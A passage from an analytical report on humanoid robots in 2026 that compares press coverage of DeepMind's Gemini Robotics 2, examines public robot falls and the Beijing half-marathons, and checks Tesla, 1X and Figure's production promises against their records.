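A robot that is 25% faster and succeeds twice as often completes two and a half times as many tasks per hour. But without the original time per task, nobody can tell whether that is close to a worker's pace. Utomo adds that Apollo 2 is a platform for collecting data, and that Apptronik's commercial robot will be the Apollo 3, which had no release date in August.

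### How the press received the new model

Much of the November coverage led with the highest success rate, 96%. Both Chinese reports put it in their headlines, as did the car-industry site Gasgoo in *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). InfoQ's headline had no figure.

This was a change from July, when The Next Web focused on the weak results, partly because DeepMind gave reporters different material. The July charts showed success rates of 92% and 36% side by side for the same hand, so the contrast was hard to miss. In November, DeepMind gave reporters a single figure from a famous carmaker's factory, which made a better headline.

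凤凰网 was the most careful of the four. It separated the laboratory results from the pilot, listed what DeepMind had left out, and noted that only Google's robotics partners could use the model, so outsiders still couldn't check the rates themselves. It also pointed out that a 99.5% safety score, easily mistaken for Gemini Robotics 2.5's, belongs to Gemini 4 Argon. The score comes from ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a new DeepMind test of whether a model resists dangerous instructions disguised as ordinary ones. ER 2 scored 82% on the same test.

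The new VLA's safety figures attracted less attention. The model can adjust a robot's movements during a task to avoid hazards, and 智东西 reports that this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. The report doesn't give the rates before or after. A 43% improvement could take a robot from 65% to 93%, or from 35% to 50%, and a robot at 50% would not be safe to stand near.

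## Short reports by Digital Trends, The Verge and outlets outside the United States

Most people who heard about Gemini Robotics 2 probably read a headline and a few hundred words, and never saw DeepMind's charts. Reports of that length have room to mention how slowly the robots move, how often they succeed and who can use the models, but some included all three details while others included none. Several writers also said the new model had good balance, which DeepMind's announcement didn't claim.

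### Where "better balance" came from

*Google's new AI gives robots better balance, smarter hands, and teamwork capabilities* (Agarwal, 2026) covered the release for the consumer technology site Digital Trends on the evening of 30 July. The article takes two minutes to read. Its headline follows the summary under the title of DeepMind's announcement item by item. Parada lists "intelligent whole-body control, fine dexterity, and teamwork" there, and "smarter hands" and "teamwork capabilities" are fair plain-English versions of the last two.

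"Better balance" is a separate claim from whole-body control, because a model can control a robot's whole body and still let it fall over. Parada's post mentions balance once, in a sentence about what a world built for humans demands of people. It includes no count of falls and no test in which somebody pushed the robot. The word "better" is also odd, because DeepMind's earlier models controlled only a humanoid's upper body and so had no record of balancing to improve on.

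Other writers made the same addition. *Gemini Robotics 2 contrôle un humanoïde de la tête aux pieds* (Junet, 2026), on the Quebec technology site Branchez-Vous, describes Apollo 2 as handling objects while keeping its balance. *Gemini Robotics 2 : Google dévoile sa nouvelle IA* (Colinmaire, 2026), on the French site Aruco, and *Next-Generation Humanoid Robots Can Learn, Move and Work Together*, in the Indian trade publication Electronics For You, both list balance among the robot's abilities. Maria Deutscher makes the strongest claim in SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026), writing, without attribution, that the model can adjust the robot's centre of gravity "in a way that minimizes the risk of falls".

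These writers may have only described what they saw. Apollo 2 crouches in the videos without toppling over, but a separate low-level controller could be keeping it upright rather than DeepMind's model. If so, much of the credit may belong to Apptronik, the robot's maker. A Digital Trends reader who had just watched the Computex clip could easily have concluded that Google had fixed the problem, but DeepMind hadn't published any evidence for that.

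The summary line with Agarwal's article adds that the robots do all this "while staying safer around humans". On DeepMind's proximity test, ER 2 was safer than the company's previous planner, which did badly, but the test evaluates a planner rather than a complete robot. Neither the headline nor the summary line gives a success rate, states a limitation or mentions a robot falling.

### Hundreds of steps or hundreds of decisions

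SiliconANGLE's Deutscher called ER 2 the main highlight, while most reporters led with the walking humanoid. ER 2 is the only one of the models open to any developer, and SiliconANGLE covers technology for businesses, which may explain the choice. Deutscher also gave one of the clearer short explanations of how a planner and a VLA divide the work, with a good example of a tool call in which ER 2 could run a Google search to clarify part of a request it didn't understand.

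The article is less reliable on details. Deutscher writes that ER 2 can handle chores with "hundreds of steps" lasting several minutes, whereas Parada's post has "hundreds of decisions". A decision can be as small as judging whether the watering can has reached the bin. If a step is something like picking up the can, 300 steps in five minutes would mean one every second, from robots that DeepMind admits are slow. Even if the robot got each step right 99% of the time, it would complete all 300 without an error in only about 5% of attempts (0.99³⁰⁰).

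Deutscher also overstates the new VLA's advance by saying that earlier models controlled only a humanoid's hands. DeepMind's earlier models controlled the whole upper body.

### Five reports compared

Three more reports are useful for comparison. The best known is Roth's *Google DeepMind's new AI model can control a robot's entire body*, for the American technology site The Verge. The other two come from news agencies, whose stories other outlets often reprint. They are *Gemini Robotics 2 permite el control inteligente de todo el cuerpo* (2026), from Spain's Europa Press, and *谷歌发布新一代机器人AI模型 剑指“灵巧性”难题* (2026), from 财联社 (Cailian Press), a Chinese financial news service.

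| Report | Headline, in English | Main sources | Slow movement | Success rates | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth (US) | Google DeepMind's new AI model can control a robot's entire body | DeepMind's announcement and videos | Yes | None | No |
| Europa Press (Spain) | Gemini Robotics 2 enables intelligent whole-body control, advanced dexterity and collaboration between robots | DeepMind's announcement | No | None | Yes |
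| 财联社 (China) | Google releases new-generation robot AI model, taking aim at the "dexterity" problem | Google's statements and two DeepMind managers | Yes | 92% for unscrewing a bulb; "relatively low" for bags | Yes |
| Electronics For You (India) | Next-Generation Humanoid Robots Can Learn, Move and Work Together | DeepMind's announcement | No | None | No |
| Junet (Canada) | Gemini Robotics 2 wants to give all robots the same brain | DeepMind's announcement and product page | Yes | 92%, 44%, 40% and 36% | Yes |

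None of the five reports quotes an expert outside Google, mentions a humanoid falling, or explains that DeepMind had trained the model for the tasks in the videos. The sample is small and was chosen by availability, so other short reports may well be better or worse.

Roth and Junet each wrote about 350 words, so length doesn't explain the differences. In one sentence, Roth lists sealing a ziplock bag, tying a rubbish bag and unscrewing a light bulb as things the new model enables robots to do. Readers of The Verge couldn't tell from the article that, by DeepMind's own figures, the robot usually failed at the first two tasks and nearly always managed the third.

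Junet writes that the same hands can unscrew a bulb, close a ziplock and "tenter de nouer" (try to tie) a rubbish bag. Junet hedges only the last task, although the hands succeeded slightly less often with the ziplock. Junet then gives the success rates for all three tasks, adds the 36% rate for screwing the bulb back in, and warns that Gemini humanoids won't arrive in people's homes soon.

Junet had six days to write the article, while Roth published on the day of the release. Parada gives success rates only in charts, so a reporter working quickly from the text could miss them. But 财联社 had its report online by 18:37 UTC on 30 July, in the middle of the night in Beijing and less than four hours after Hansen and Xu published their post. The report included the 92%, the warning about bags and the access terms. 财联社 may have copied the 92% from Bloomberg, which had also reported it, but that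 would have taken little time too.

Europa Press published its report four days after the release and included no success rates or information about speed. Its headline is a nearly direct translation of a sentence in Parada's post, which says the release "unlocks intelligent whole-body control, advanced dexterity, and multi-robot collaboration". The agency retells the watering-can example but omits the admission about speed that immediately follows it in the post. Parada wrote that "we can ask" Apollo 2 to move the can, meaning DeepMind's team, but the Spanish version says "los usuarios podrán pedir" (users will be able to ask) for it. The report doesn't mention until its last paragraph that only early-access partners can use the model that moves the robot.

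Electronics For You made a more serious mistake. It wrote under its headline that humanoids can adapt to new surroundings and work with other robots "with very little training". DeepMind made that claim about adapting On-Device 2 to new two-armed robots, not about how much training Apollo 2 needed to tidy a shelf. DeepMind made the two easy to confuse, because the introduction to Parada's post goes from a humanoid cleaning a room to "this profound intelligence" adapting to new bodies in a few hours, and names the separate model only later.

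### What a Chinese news agency added

Of the five reports, 财联社's has the most information that isn't in Parada's post. 财联社 opens by writing that DeepMind "声称" (claims) its model can coordinate a humanoid's whole body, and it calls the watering-can demonstration pre-recorded. But Roth writes that the company "notes" that ER 2 is its safest robotics model, which implies that the statement is true. "Says" would have been more neutral.

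The report also describes how Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought several robotics start-ups, later cut back, and closed its Everyday Robots division in 2023. This history is useful for anyone wondering how long Google will stick with humanoids.

In its most interesting passage, DeepMind's Kanishka Rao says the robots are slow because they still have to stop and think about decisions that people make by intuition. On the same day, Hansen and Xu wrote that ER 2 removed such pauses by planning ahead. Both accounts could be right if the planner no longer causes delays but the VLA still does, or if the pauses are shorter but haven't gone away. Asking Rao which it was would have been more useful to readers than describing the watering can again.

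财联社 also reports that DeepMind was offering the two VLAs to more than 100 trusted testers as well as its early partners. A reporter who wanted an outside opinion could therefore have contacted more people than the phrase "early-access partners" suggests, though some may have signed non-disclosure agreements.

### "From feet to fingertips"

The announcement itself uses its most widely repeated phrase, "from feet to fingertips", in two senses. In the line under the title, Parada writes "From feet to fingertips — we are teaching robots" whole-body control, which describes unfinished work. Further down, the model "is capable of controlling full humanoids, from feet to fingertips", which describes a finished ability. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics*, also repeats the phrase.

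The Verge used the second version in the line below its headline, with "feet to fingertips" in quotation marks. The Next Web put the phrase in its headline but opened the article by pointing out that the robots were still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. *Le nouveau modèle IA « Gemini Robotics 2 » de Google DeepMind*, on the French developer site Developpez.com, opens with a nearly word-for-word translation of The Next Web's introduction. It renders the phrase as "de la pointe des pieds jusqu'au bout des doigts" (from the tips of the toes to the ends of the fingers), and Europa Press also mentioned toes.

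In Aruco's headline, the model controls humanoids "de la tête aux pieds" ("from head to toe"). The headline puts the phrase in quotation marks, although Parada never used it. Junet's article uses the same idiom in its browser-tab title. The idiom is natural French, but it leaves out the fingers, which performed the hardest tasks in DeepMind's tests. Both writers mentioned the fingers in the text, and Colinmaire also warned that results varied widely.

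Outlets framed the model differently. The Robot Report, a robotics trade site, attributed the claim to the company in its headline, *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026). A German finance portal gave its report a neutral headline, *Google Deepmind veröffentlicht neues KI-Modell für Roboter* (2026), but its teaser promised "Ganzkörperkontrolle für alltagstaugliche Roboter", or whole-body control for robots fit for everyday use. DeepMind hadn't claimed that its robots were ready for everyday use. Junet covered the same subject under the heading "prototypes rather than domestic robots".

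Every version of the phrase suggests a single whole-body skill. None of DeepMind's published rates is labelled as covering a job that needs both walking and delicate finger work, such as crossing a room to tie up a full rubbish bag, so they don't show whether the robot has such a skill. In November, Parada's summary line for Gemini Robotics 2.5 no longer mentioned body parts and instead advertised "dexterity, reliability, and safety".

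### How much a short report can do

Roth's article shows what such reports do well. It gave readers an accurate account of what Google had announced on the day of the announcement, and it attributes the information to Google throughout. It also includes the company's admission about speed, even though that makes the news less exciting. Its errors are small. For instance, Roth has Apollo 2 instructing "Google's dual-arm robot" to put tools in a bin, when ER 2 was coordinating both robots and the dual-arm one was probably a Franka Duo.

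Reading several of these reports adds little to reading one. Someone who saw the release in The Verge, Europa Press and Electronics For You might think three newsrooms had confirmed it, but all three relied on the same company announcement. Developpez.com and The Next Web have essentially the same introduction in two languages.

A writer of short news items may not have time to call an independent roboticist, but looking at DeepMind's charts takes only a minute or two. Adding three numbers from them to Roth's sentence about the ziplock, the rubbish bag and the light bulb would have given readers a much better idea of what the robot could do.

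## Earlier humanoid falls in Moscow, Miami and Beijing

By July 2026, several humanoids had already fallen over in public. TechSpot's report on the Computex collapse mentioned one of them, the Russian robot AIdol. Another widely shared clip showed Tesla's Optimus falling in Miami, and viewers argued about who had been controlling it. Each clip shows only one robot failing once. Beijing's humanoid half-marathons in April 2025 and April 2026 are better evidence, because we know how many teams started and how many finished.

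### AIdol in Moscow

AIdol walked onto a Moscow stage on 11 November 2025 with two people beside it, to "Gonna Fly Now", the theme from *Rocky*. According to Meduza's *Russia's AI robot stumbles and falls on its face in debut appearance* (2025), it tried to wave to the audience, lost its balance and fell. Euronews' *Russia's first AI-powered humanoid robot AIDOL collapses during its onstage debut* (2025) reported that staff rushed to hide it behind black curtains. They then carried it off. It came back later and stayed on its feet with help.

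The company has offered several causes. Vladimir Vitukhin, its chief executive, told journalists that the robot's stereo cameras were sensitive to lighting and that the hall was dark. According to Euronews, he told the Russian outlet RBK that the cause could have been poor lighting "or a malfunction". Sciencing's *Russia's First AI-Powered Robot Suffered An Embarrassing Fate* reports that the company later blamed the calibration of its motion-control algorithm.

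Darkness is a weak explanation by itself. Stereo cameras judge distance by comparing two images, and they do this badly when there is little to see. But a robot standing on a flat floor can balance using its tilt and joint sensors, which work in the dark. Waving shouldn't have been hard either. AIdol weighs 209 pounds (about 95 kg), according to Storyboard18 (2025), an Indian business site relaying *The New York Times*. If one arm weighs 5 kg, which is a guess, and its weight moves 30 cm forward, the robot's centre of mass shifts by

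(5 ÷ 95) × 30 cm ≈ 1.6 cm

A foot is long enough to absorb that, so a decent balance controller should have kept the robot upright. The calibration explanation fits better, and so does a warning that Meduza mentions. Alexey Yuzhakov, who heads Russia's National Technological Coalition, had said beforehand that AIdol's developers had invested little in its walking. They seem to have been prouder of its face, which they said could show at least 12 basic emotions and "hundreds" of micro-expressions.

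Vitukhin described learning as "when a successful mistake turns into knowledge, and an unsuccessful one into experience", and then said he hoped this mistake would become experience. By his own definitions, that makes the fall an unsuccessful mistake. He may have muddled his aphorism, but his response was still franker than Qualcomm's claim that its safety systems had "worked as intended".

Semafor's *Russian robot's viral tumble shows messy reality of humanoids* (2025) was more positive than most coverage, calling AIdol a "still impressive achievement" for a team that says it has no large corporation or government money behind it. That's fair, although the company hasn't disclosed which AI system the robot uses, so outsiders can't learn much about that system from the robot's walk or its fall.

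### Optimus in Miami

Less than a month later, on 6 and 7 December, Tesla held a public event at its Miami showroom. *The Future of Autonomy Visualized* (2025), Tesla's notice for the event, advertised a journey "inside the digital mind" that guides its cars and Optimus, with a simulation of what the machines see. Optimus was also there, handing out bottles of water, posing for photographs and dancing.

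IBTimes UK's *Optimus' Fall Reveals Tesla's Autonomy Hype is Just Human Control* recounts that a video of the fall then appeared on Reddit. In the video, Optimus moves its arms too fast and knocks over several bottles. It then moves its hands as if taking off a virtual-reality headset and falls on its back. The robot wasn't wearing a headset, but people who operate robots remotely often do, and Tesla had used headsets to train Optimus. SlashGear's *Tesla Robot Takes A Tumble After Teleoperator Crashes Out* (2025) reproduced a widely quoted post asserting that the clip "clearly has a guy take the headset off".

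An operator is the likeliest explanation. The gesture is oddly specific, it has no use in serving water, and Tesla had used hidden operators at a party the year before. But other explanations are possible:

- Optimus may have been copying its training. If Tesla recorded operators in headsets and left the ends of some sessions in the data, a model could have learned to take off a headset that wasn't there. Trimming such recordings is routine, so this would be a rather careless mistake.
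- The arms may have been reacting to the fall. Robots and people both throw up their arms when they tip backwards. The order of events matters here, and accounts of it differ slightly. Notebookcheck puts the gesture before the loss of balance, which counts against this theory, while Electrek (2025) has Optimus making it "as it crashed to the floor".

Tesla doesn't appear to have explained the fall or said who or what was controlling the robot. Its records of the session would presumably show both.

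Even if there was an operator, that doesn't fully explain why Optimus fell. Notebookcheck suggests that the sudden gesture shifted the robot's weight too quickly. But operators usually steer a humanoid's arms and hands while software keeps it upright, and that software should work even when the operator is clumsy. Either Tesla's balance control couldn't handle a fast arm movement, or taking off the headset triggered some kind of shutdown.

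Electrek argued that the fall was not unusual, since Boston Dynamics had published reels of its own robots falling without losing credibility. It rightly attributed Tesla's embarrassment to the sign that a person was controlling the robot at an event about autonomy. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), published in Fortune, also treated the clip mainly as a reason to doubt the robot's autonomy.

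### Two half-marathons in Beijing

Neither clip comes with a record of how often the same robot stayed upright. The Beijing races provide some of that information. Both races covered the standard half-marathon distance of 21.0975 km in E-Town, a technology district in south-east Beijing.

| | 19 April 2025 | 19 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | Just over 100 |
| Teams that finished | 6 | 47 |
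| Share that finished | 30% | About 46% |
| Time limit | 4 hours | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| Winner | Tiangong Ultra | Lightning, made by Honor |
| Winning time | 2:40:42 | 50:26 |
| How the winner found its way | Followed a human pacer | Autonomous navigation |
| Teams using autonomous navigation | Few, if any | 38% |
| Falls by the winner | 1 | 1 |

The 2025 entry and winning time come from the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025). Bloomberg's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) reports that four of 21 robots finished within four hours. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) reports six finishers out of 20, so two teams probably took longer than four hours.

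The figure of 47 finishers in 2026 comes from *Humanoid robots breaks human marathon record! How much progress has been made?* (Chenxi, 2026), which gives a completion rate of "over 45%". Since more than 100 teams took part, between 101 and 104 must have started. Some reports call the winner, Lightning, "Flash", and others call it "Shandian". Honor, a Chinese phone maker, had several robots in the race under the name Lightning, so it is easy to mistake which one fell.

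Tiangong Ultra fell once in 2025 and used three batteries, according to Bloomberg. *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon* (Yang, 2026) reported that Lightning hit a barricade in the final sprint in 2026 and fell, and that staff had to get it going again. A ten-second clip of either winner could have looked as bad as the one from Moscow. But if Lightning's strides averaged a metre, it fell once in about 21,000 strides, whereas AIdol fell soon after walking on stage.

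No total count of falls has been found for either race. The number of teams that dropped out is not a reliable substitute, because both winners fell and still finished, while some other robots stopped early without falling. One of these was Little Giant, a 75-centimetre robot whose college student builders had planned to run only the first three miles. The 2025 rules also let a team send in a substitute robot for a time penalty, and one finisher used three, so a team could finish even if no single robot completed the course.

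Still, a rough denominator helps a great deal. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026) mentions a robot that fell flat at the starting line. Suppose each of 102 robots had only a 1% chance of doing that. The chance of at least one such fall would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰² ≈ 0.64

Anyone filming the start would probably have got a funny clip, even though 99 robots in 100 could be expected to set off safely.

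### What improved in a year

The winning time fell by more than two-thirds, to less than the human record of 57:20. The improvement in reliability is less certain. With only 20 teams in the first race, a gap as large as the one between 30% and 46% would occur by chance about one time in five. Counting only the four teams that beat the 2025 limit makes the rise larger, from 20% to 46%, and the 2026 limit was stricter. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026), ten times as many universities took part as in the first year. If many of their teams were beginners, the overall rate would understate how much the best teams improved.

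Much of the gain came from changes to the battery system and cooling rather than the robot's intelligence. Chenxi reports that Lightning ran more than 10 km on a battery, when 4 to 5 km had been common, and changed batteries only once. A swap now took 10 seconds instead of three or four minutes, and the robot no longer had to restart. Cooling lowered joint temperatures from 70–80°C to 60°C. This matters because a hot motor has to reduce its power or risk damage, and a robot can easily fall when a leg suddenly weakens.

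In Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), Alan Fern, who trains two-legged robots at Oregon State University, credited the result to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment" and saw no scientific advance in the running itself. The winning robot, which beat the human record, had a highly specialised body with big hip and knee motors, light shins and thin arms. Honor had left off the hands, so the robot couldn't have attempted any of DeepMind's chart tasks.

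Navigation did change. In 2025, Bloomberg reported, Tiangong Ultra copied a person who ran ahead wearing a signalling device, and most of the others had operators with joysticks running alongside. In 2026, the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2 to encourage teams to do without an operator, as Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) explains. This decided the race. A remote-controlled Honor robot crossed the line first in 48:19, but its adjusted time was

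48:19 × 1.2 ≈ 57:59

which put it behind three autonomous robots, and incidentally behind the human record.

"Autonomous" had a narrow meaning here. Li (2026) reports in *从能跑能跳到能干活,2026机器人半马释放产业升级信号* that staff could step in with these robots in four kinds of situation. Picking Lightning up after its crash was presumably one of them. The robots also knew the course in advance. Fern calls this "specialized autonomy" and compares it with early self-driving cars that could stay in a lane. He suggests that a harder test would be for a robot to cross a crowded market in an unfamiliar place without hitting anyone.

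Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, dismissed the race as "just a stupid publicity stunt". He is right that a buyer can learn nothing about safety around people from a robot running on a mapped course away from crowds. But he is too harsh about the race as a test of machinery, because running for 50 minutes exposes weak joints, bad cooling and short battery life far better than walking across a stage does. The results were also public, even when they were embarrassing.

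### Sorting failures by what broke

Judging by the causes of the falls, only some of these clips are very informative about AI, though viewers tend to label them all "AI fails".

| What failed | Examples | What it reveals about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Balance and motion control | AIdol, probably; stumbles on bends and obstacles in Beijing | How good the walking software is, but little about understanding or planning |
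| Power and heat | Flat batteries and overheated joints in the 2025 race | Almost nothing |
| Communication | The Computex robot, if Qualcomm is right | Almost nothing |
| Remote operation | Optimus in Miami, if the suspicion is right | That the AI may not have been doing the task at all |
| Recognition and planning | Misjudged targets and failed grasps at Beijing's robot games | A great deal |

Balance failures are the hardest of these to interpret, because the software that controls balance often is AI. Many teams train it by reinforcement learning, in which a simulated robot tries movements and earns rewards for the ones that keep it running. Bad training can make a robot fall. When a G1 humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell at the starting line in 2025, Unitree said that a client had entered the robot without using Unitree's algorithms. That explanation is convenient for the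 company but plausible, because the same robot can run well or badly depending on its software.

Power was a major problem in the first race. Caixin Global's *Beijing's Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They'll Be Back* (2025) lists overheating and batteries along with poor stability. Overheating and battery problems matter to buyers because a robot that overheats after an hour can't work a warehouse shift. A better AI model would do little to fix them.

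Communication faults are probably more common on stage than in a laboratory. Vitaly Bulatov, whose company Ultimate Bots puts on live robot contests, lists "congested RF" (crowded radio frequencies) first among the hazards of a show in *Zero Second Takes*, followed by stage heat, hard impacts and having only one take. Bulatov is promoting robot sport, so he has a reason to make it sound demanding, but his point about radio is valid.

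If a person was remotely operating Optimus in Miami, its success in handing out bottles is no better evidence about Tesla's AI than its fall is.

At the second World Humanoid Robot Games, which ended in Beijing on 26 August 2026, robots fell as the starting pistol went off and crashed into the wall at the end of the track because they couldn't brake. In Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026), Unitree engineer Gao Naixiang also described robots that misjudged their targets, failed to grasp things or stopped partway through a movement. These failures got less attention, but they bear most directly on general-purpose robots because they involve tasks that DeepMind's models are supposed to do. They are dull to watch and unlikely to go viral.

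Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026) reported that the games had 2,056 robots and 1,301 matches, so a reel of a dozen crashes would cover about 1% of the matches. The winner of one 100-metre final finished in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt. Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the company that developed the winning robot, nevertheless gave today's humanoids 60 points out of 100, with most of the missing 40 depending on steady control over long periods.

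### Why people share falls and misread them

A robot's mistakes can make people like it more. For *To Err Is Robot* (2017), Nicole Mirnig and colleagues had 45 people answer questions from a small humanoid and build things with Lego under its instructions. People whose robot made errors liked it significantly more than people whose robot made none, and didn't rate it significantly less intelligent. This fits the affectionate tone of much of the coverage, including Creative Bloq's delight in the Computex clip.

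People sometimes follow a robot's instructions even after seeing it make mistakes. For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Maha Salem and colleagues had 40 people spend time with a home robot that either worked properly or behaved erratically. People rated the erratic robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but this made little difference to whether they went along with its odd requests. For *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues filled a building with artificial smoke and had a robot show people the way out. All 26 participants followed it, including the half it had guided badly a few minutes earlier.

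These were small experiments with people in the same room as a robot, which is different from watching a stranger's robot fall on Reddit. But they suggest that laughing at a robot does not reliably predict how cautious someone will be around one, so people who enjoy clips of falling humanoids may still stand too close to one.

Viewers also supply their own stories about a fall, without needing to know why the robot fell. A clip that spread in 2023 showed Digit, a warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, collapsing while it stacked boxes at a trade show. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics share their thoughts on falling bots*, some people reacted as though the robot had shut itself down because of the nature of the work, and Agility eventually had to issue a statement saying that it hadn't. With AIdol, the story was political. Sciencing found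 the humour "cathartic" because it let people laugh at AI and the Russian state together.

Brooks has argued for years that people mistake performance for competence. When a person runs a half-marathon, we can reasonably infer good balance, eyesight and stamina, so viewers assume a robot that runs one is generally capable. The same habit leads them to underrate robots that fall. An adult who collapsed while waving would probably be ill or drunk, and we wouldn't hand them anything fragile, but a humanoid with poor balance may still have good hands.

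*Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, covers two malfunctions. In Shenzhen, a humanoid made by the carmaker XPeng fell over on stage. In Chengdu, another robot ran into an elderly spectator and injured them, a more serious failure than the one in the funniest clip.

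## Humanoid robots promised and delivered by Tesla, 1X and Figure

In July, TechRadar's Ulanoff dismissed Tesla, Figure and 1X's promises about home robots, and Engadget listed production targets that Elon Musk had missed or was about to miss. The record up to early December 2026 mostly supports both articles. Tesla can now build hundreds of humanoids but keeps most of them, 1X's home robot still depends heavily on remote operators, and Figure's best evidence for its promises comes from one job in a car factory.

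Many of the published numbers count robots built or shipped, which is little evidence that the robots do useful work. ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites an estimate from the research firm Omdia that manufacturers shipped about 15,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. The Chinese companies Unitree and AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000, while Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer.

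Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a number in the "low thousands" were working. Most of the rest went into entertainment. If "low thousands" means 3,000, about one robot in seven was working. This is one businessman's estimate. A robot that dances in a shopping centre may be doing exactly what its owner wanted, but it isn't evidence that humanoids can do chores.

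### Tesla's targets

Musk's targets for Optimus included 1,000 robots in factories by the end of 2025 and 50,000 to 100,000 robots by 2026, according to Engadget. The site reported in July that Tesla had missed the first target and would miss the second. Tesla has since set new targets.

| Optimus target | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 robots in factories | End of 2025 | Missed |
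| 50,000 to 100,000 robots | 2026 | Out of reach |
| More than 1,000 robots a week | End of 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| First deliveries to outside customers | Around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| About 20,000 robots a week | Late 2027 at the earliest | Not yet due |

The best evidence on production comes from the news site The Information. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays the site's report that Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, went from making a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Even at 1,000 a week from the start of August to the end of December, well above the reported rate, Tesla would have made only about 22,000, so Engadget's prediction was unlikely to be wrong.

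At several hundred a week, Tesla probably passed 1,000 robots in total during August or soon after. But the first target, due eight months earlier, was for robots in factories. According to The Information, Tesla uses most of its robots for testing, training and collecting data. Those in its factories are programmed for specific tasks and work under supervision in tightly controlled areas. Tesla plans to sell a different version from the current one.

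On Tesla's earnings call in October, Musk was fairly open about the problems that remain with Optimus. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that they include the AI, the hands and making sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. The fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant rubbing, and Musk pointed out that robots can't heal as skin does. He also complained that many humanoid demonstrations are scripted routines, and promised that a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had pre-programmed would follow within a month or two.

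Tesla collects driving data from its customers' cars, but it has no similar fleet of robots. It therefore plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". At 500 robots a week, building that many would take 20 to 40 weeks. Much of the coming year's output could be used to train the robots' software, so rising production won't by itself mean that Optimus has become useful.

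*Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that customer shipments could be ready "by next year", which could be read as January, while Lambert gives the same forecast as "late 2027". Tesla's written update was vaguer than Musk, calling the Fremont line an "Early Ramp" and giving no production target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reports that in early December Musk was still pointing to late 2027, this time for large-scale production.

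### 1X and the operator behind NEO

NEO is a soft-bodied humanoid in a knitted suit, designed for homes. 1X offers it for $20,000 with priority delivery in 2026, or for $499 a month at a later date. According to The Robot Report, 1X said that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. If NEO didn't know a chore, the owner could book a 1X employee to guide it remotely, which would also produce training data.

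Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* reports that remote operators would carry out most tasks at launch, a larger role than the occasional backup which that description implies. It also summarises a hands-on test by *The Wall Street Journal*, whose reporter found NEO slow and prone to errors and saw it do nothing autonomously. 1X has not put a percentage on the operators' share, so a buyer cannot tell how much of the work the $20,000 robot would do on its own.

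Operators are also a problem for 1X's finances. Suppose a subscriber uses one for an hour a day. The subscription then brings in

$499 ÷ 30 hours ≈ $17 per operator hour

and that has to cover the operator's wages, the robot and its repairs. The operators are in the United States, so 1X would probably lose money on such a customer. With 10,000 customers like that, it would need 1,250 operators working eight-hour shifts every day. The company therefore has a strong reason to make NEO autonomous quickly, and an equally strong reason to say that it is about to.

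In a press release, 1X announced that NEO can "generate and execute actions across countless scenarios" using a model that predicts how the world will respond to the robot's movements. Other reports from 2026 are more cautious. When 1X showed new hands with a sense of touch in July, Vargas (2026) warned in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. In late October the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра (Computerra) described the robot as already on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

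1X has started manufacturing. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* covers 1X's plant in Hayward and a separate plan to place up to 10,000 NEOs with companies owned by the investment firm EQT between 2026 and 2030. Because 10,000 is a maximum, the plan as described commits EQT to very little. The first robots off the line went to 1X's laboratory and to internal home testing, according to a company announcement reposted by ohsem.me.

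heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that private customers would get their NEO robots by the end of 2026. None of these reports mentions a completed delivery to a paying household. 1X has until 31 December to deliver, but a delivery won't show that NEO can do the housework on its own. Ulanoff's scepticism about home robots "this year" looks justified, though his doubts about the next five years are harder to check.

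### Figure at BMW

Figure's record is more encouraging, partly because it started so badly. In February 2025 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, said a "fleet" of its humanoids was already at work for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that there was a single robot at the South Carolina factory. Until some time in March, it had operated only outside production hours, when it practised picking up and placing parts.

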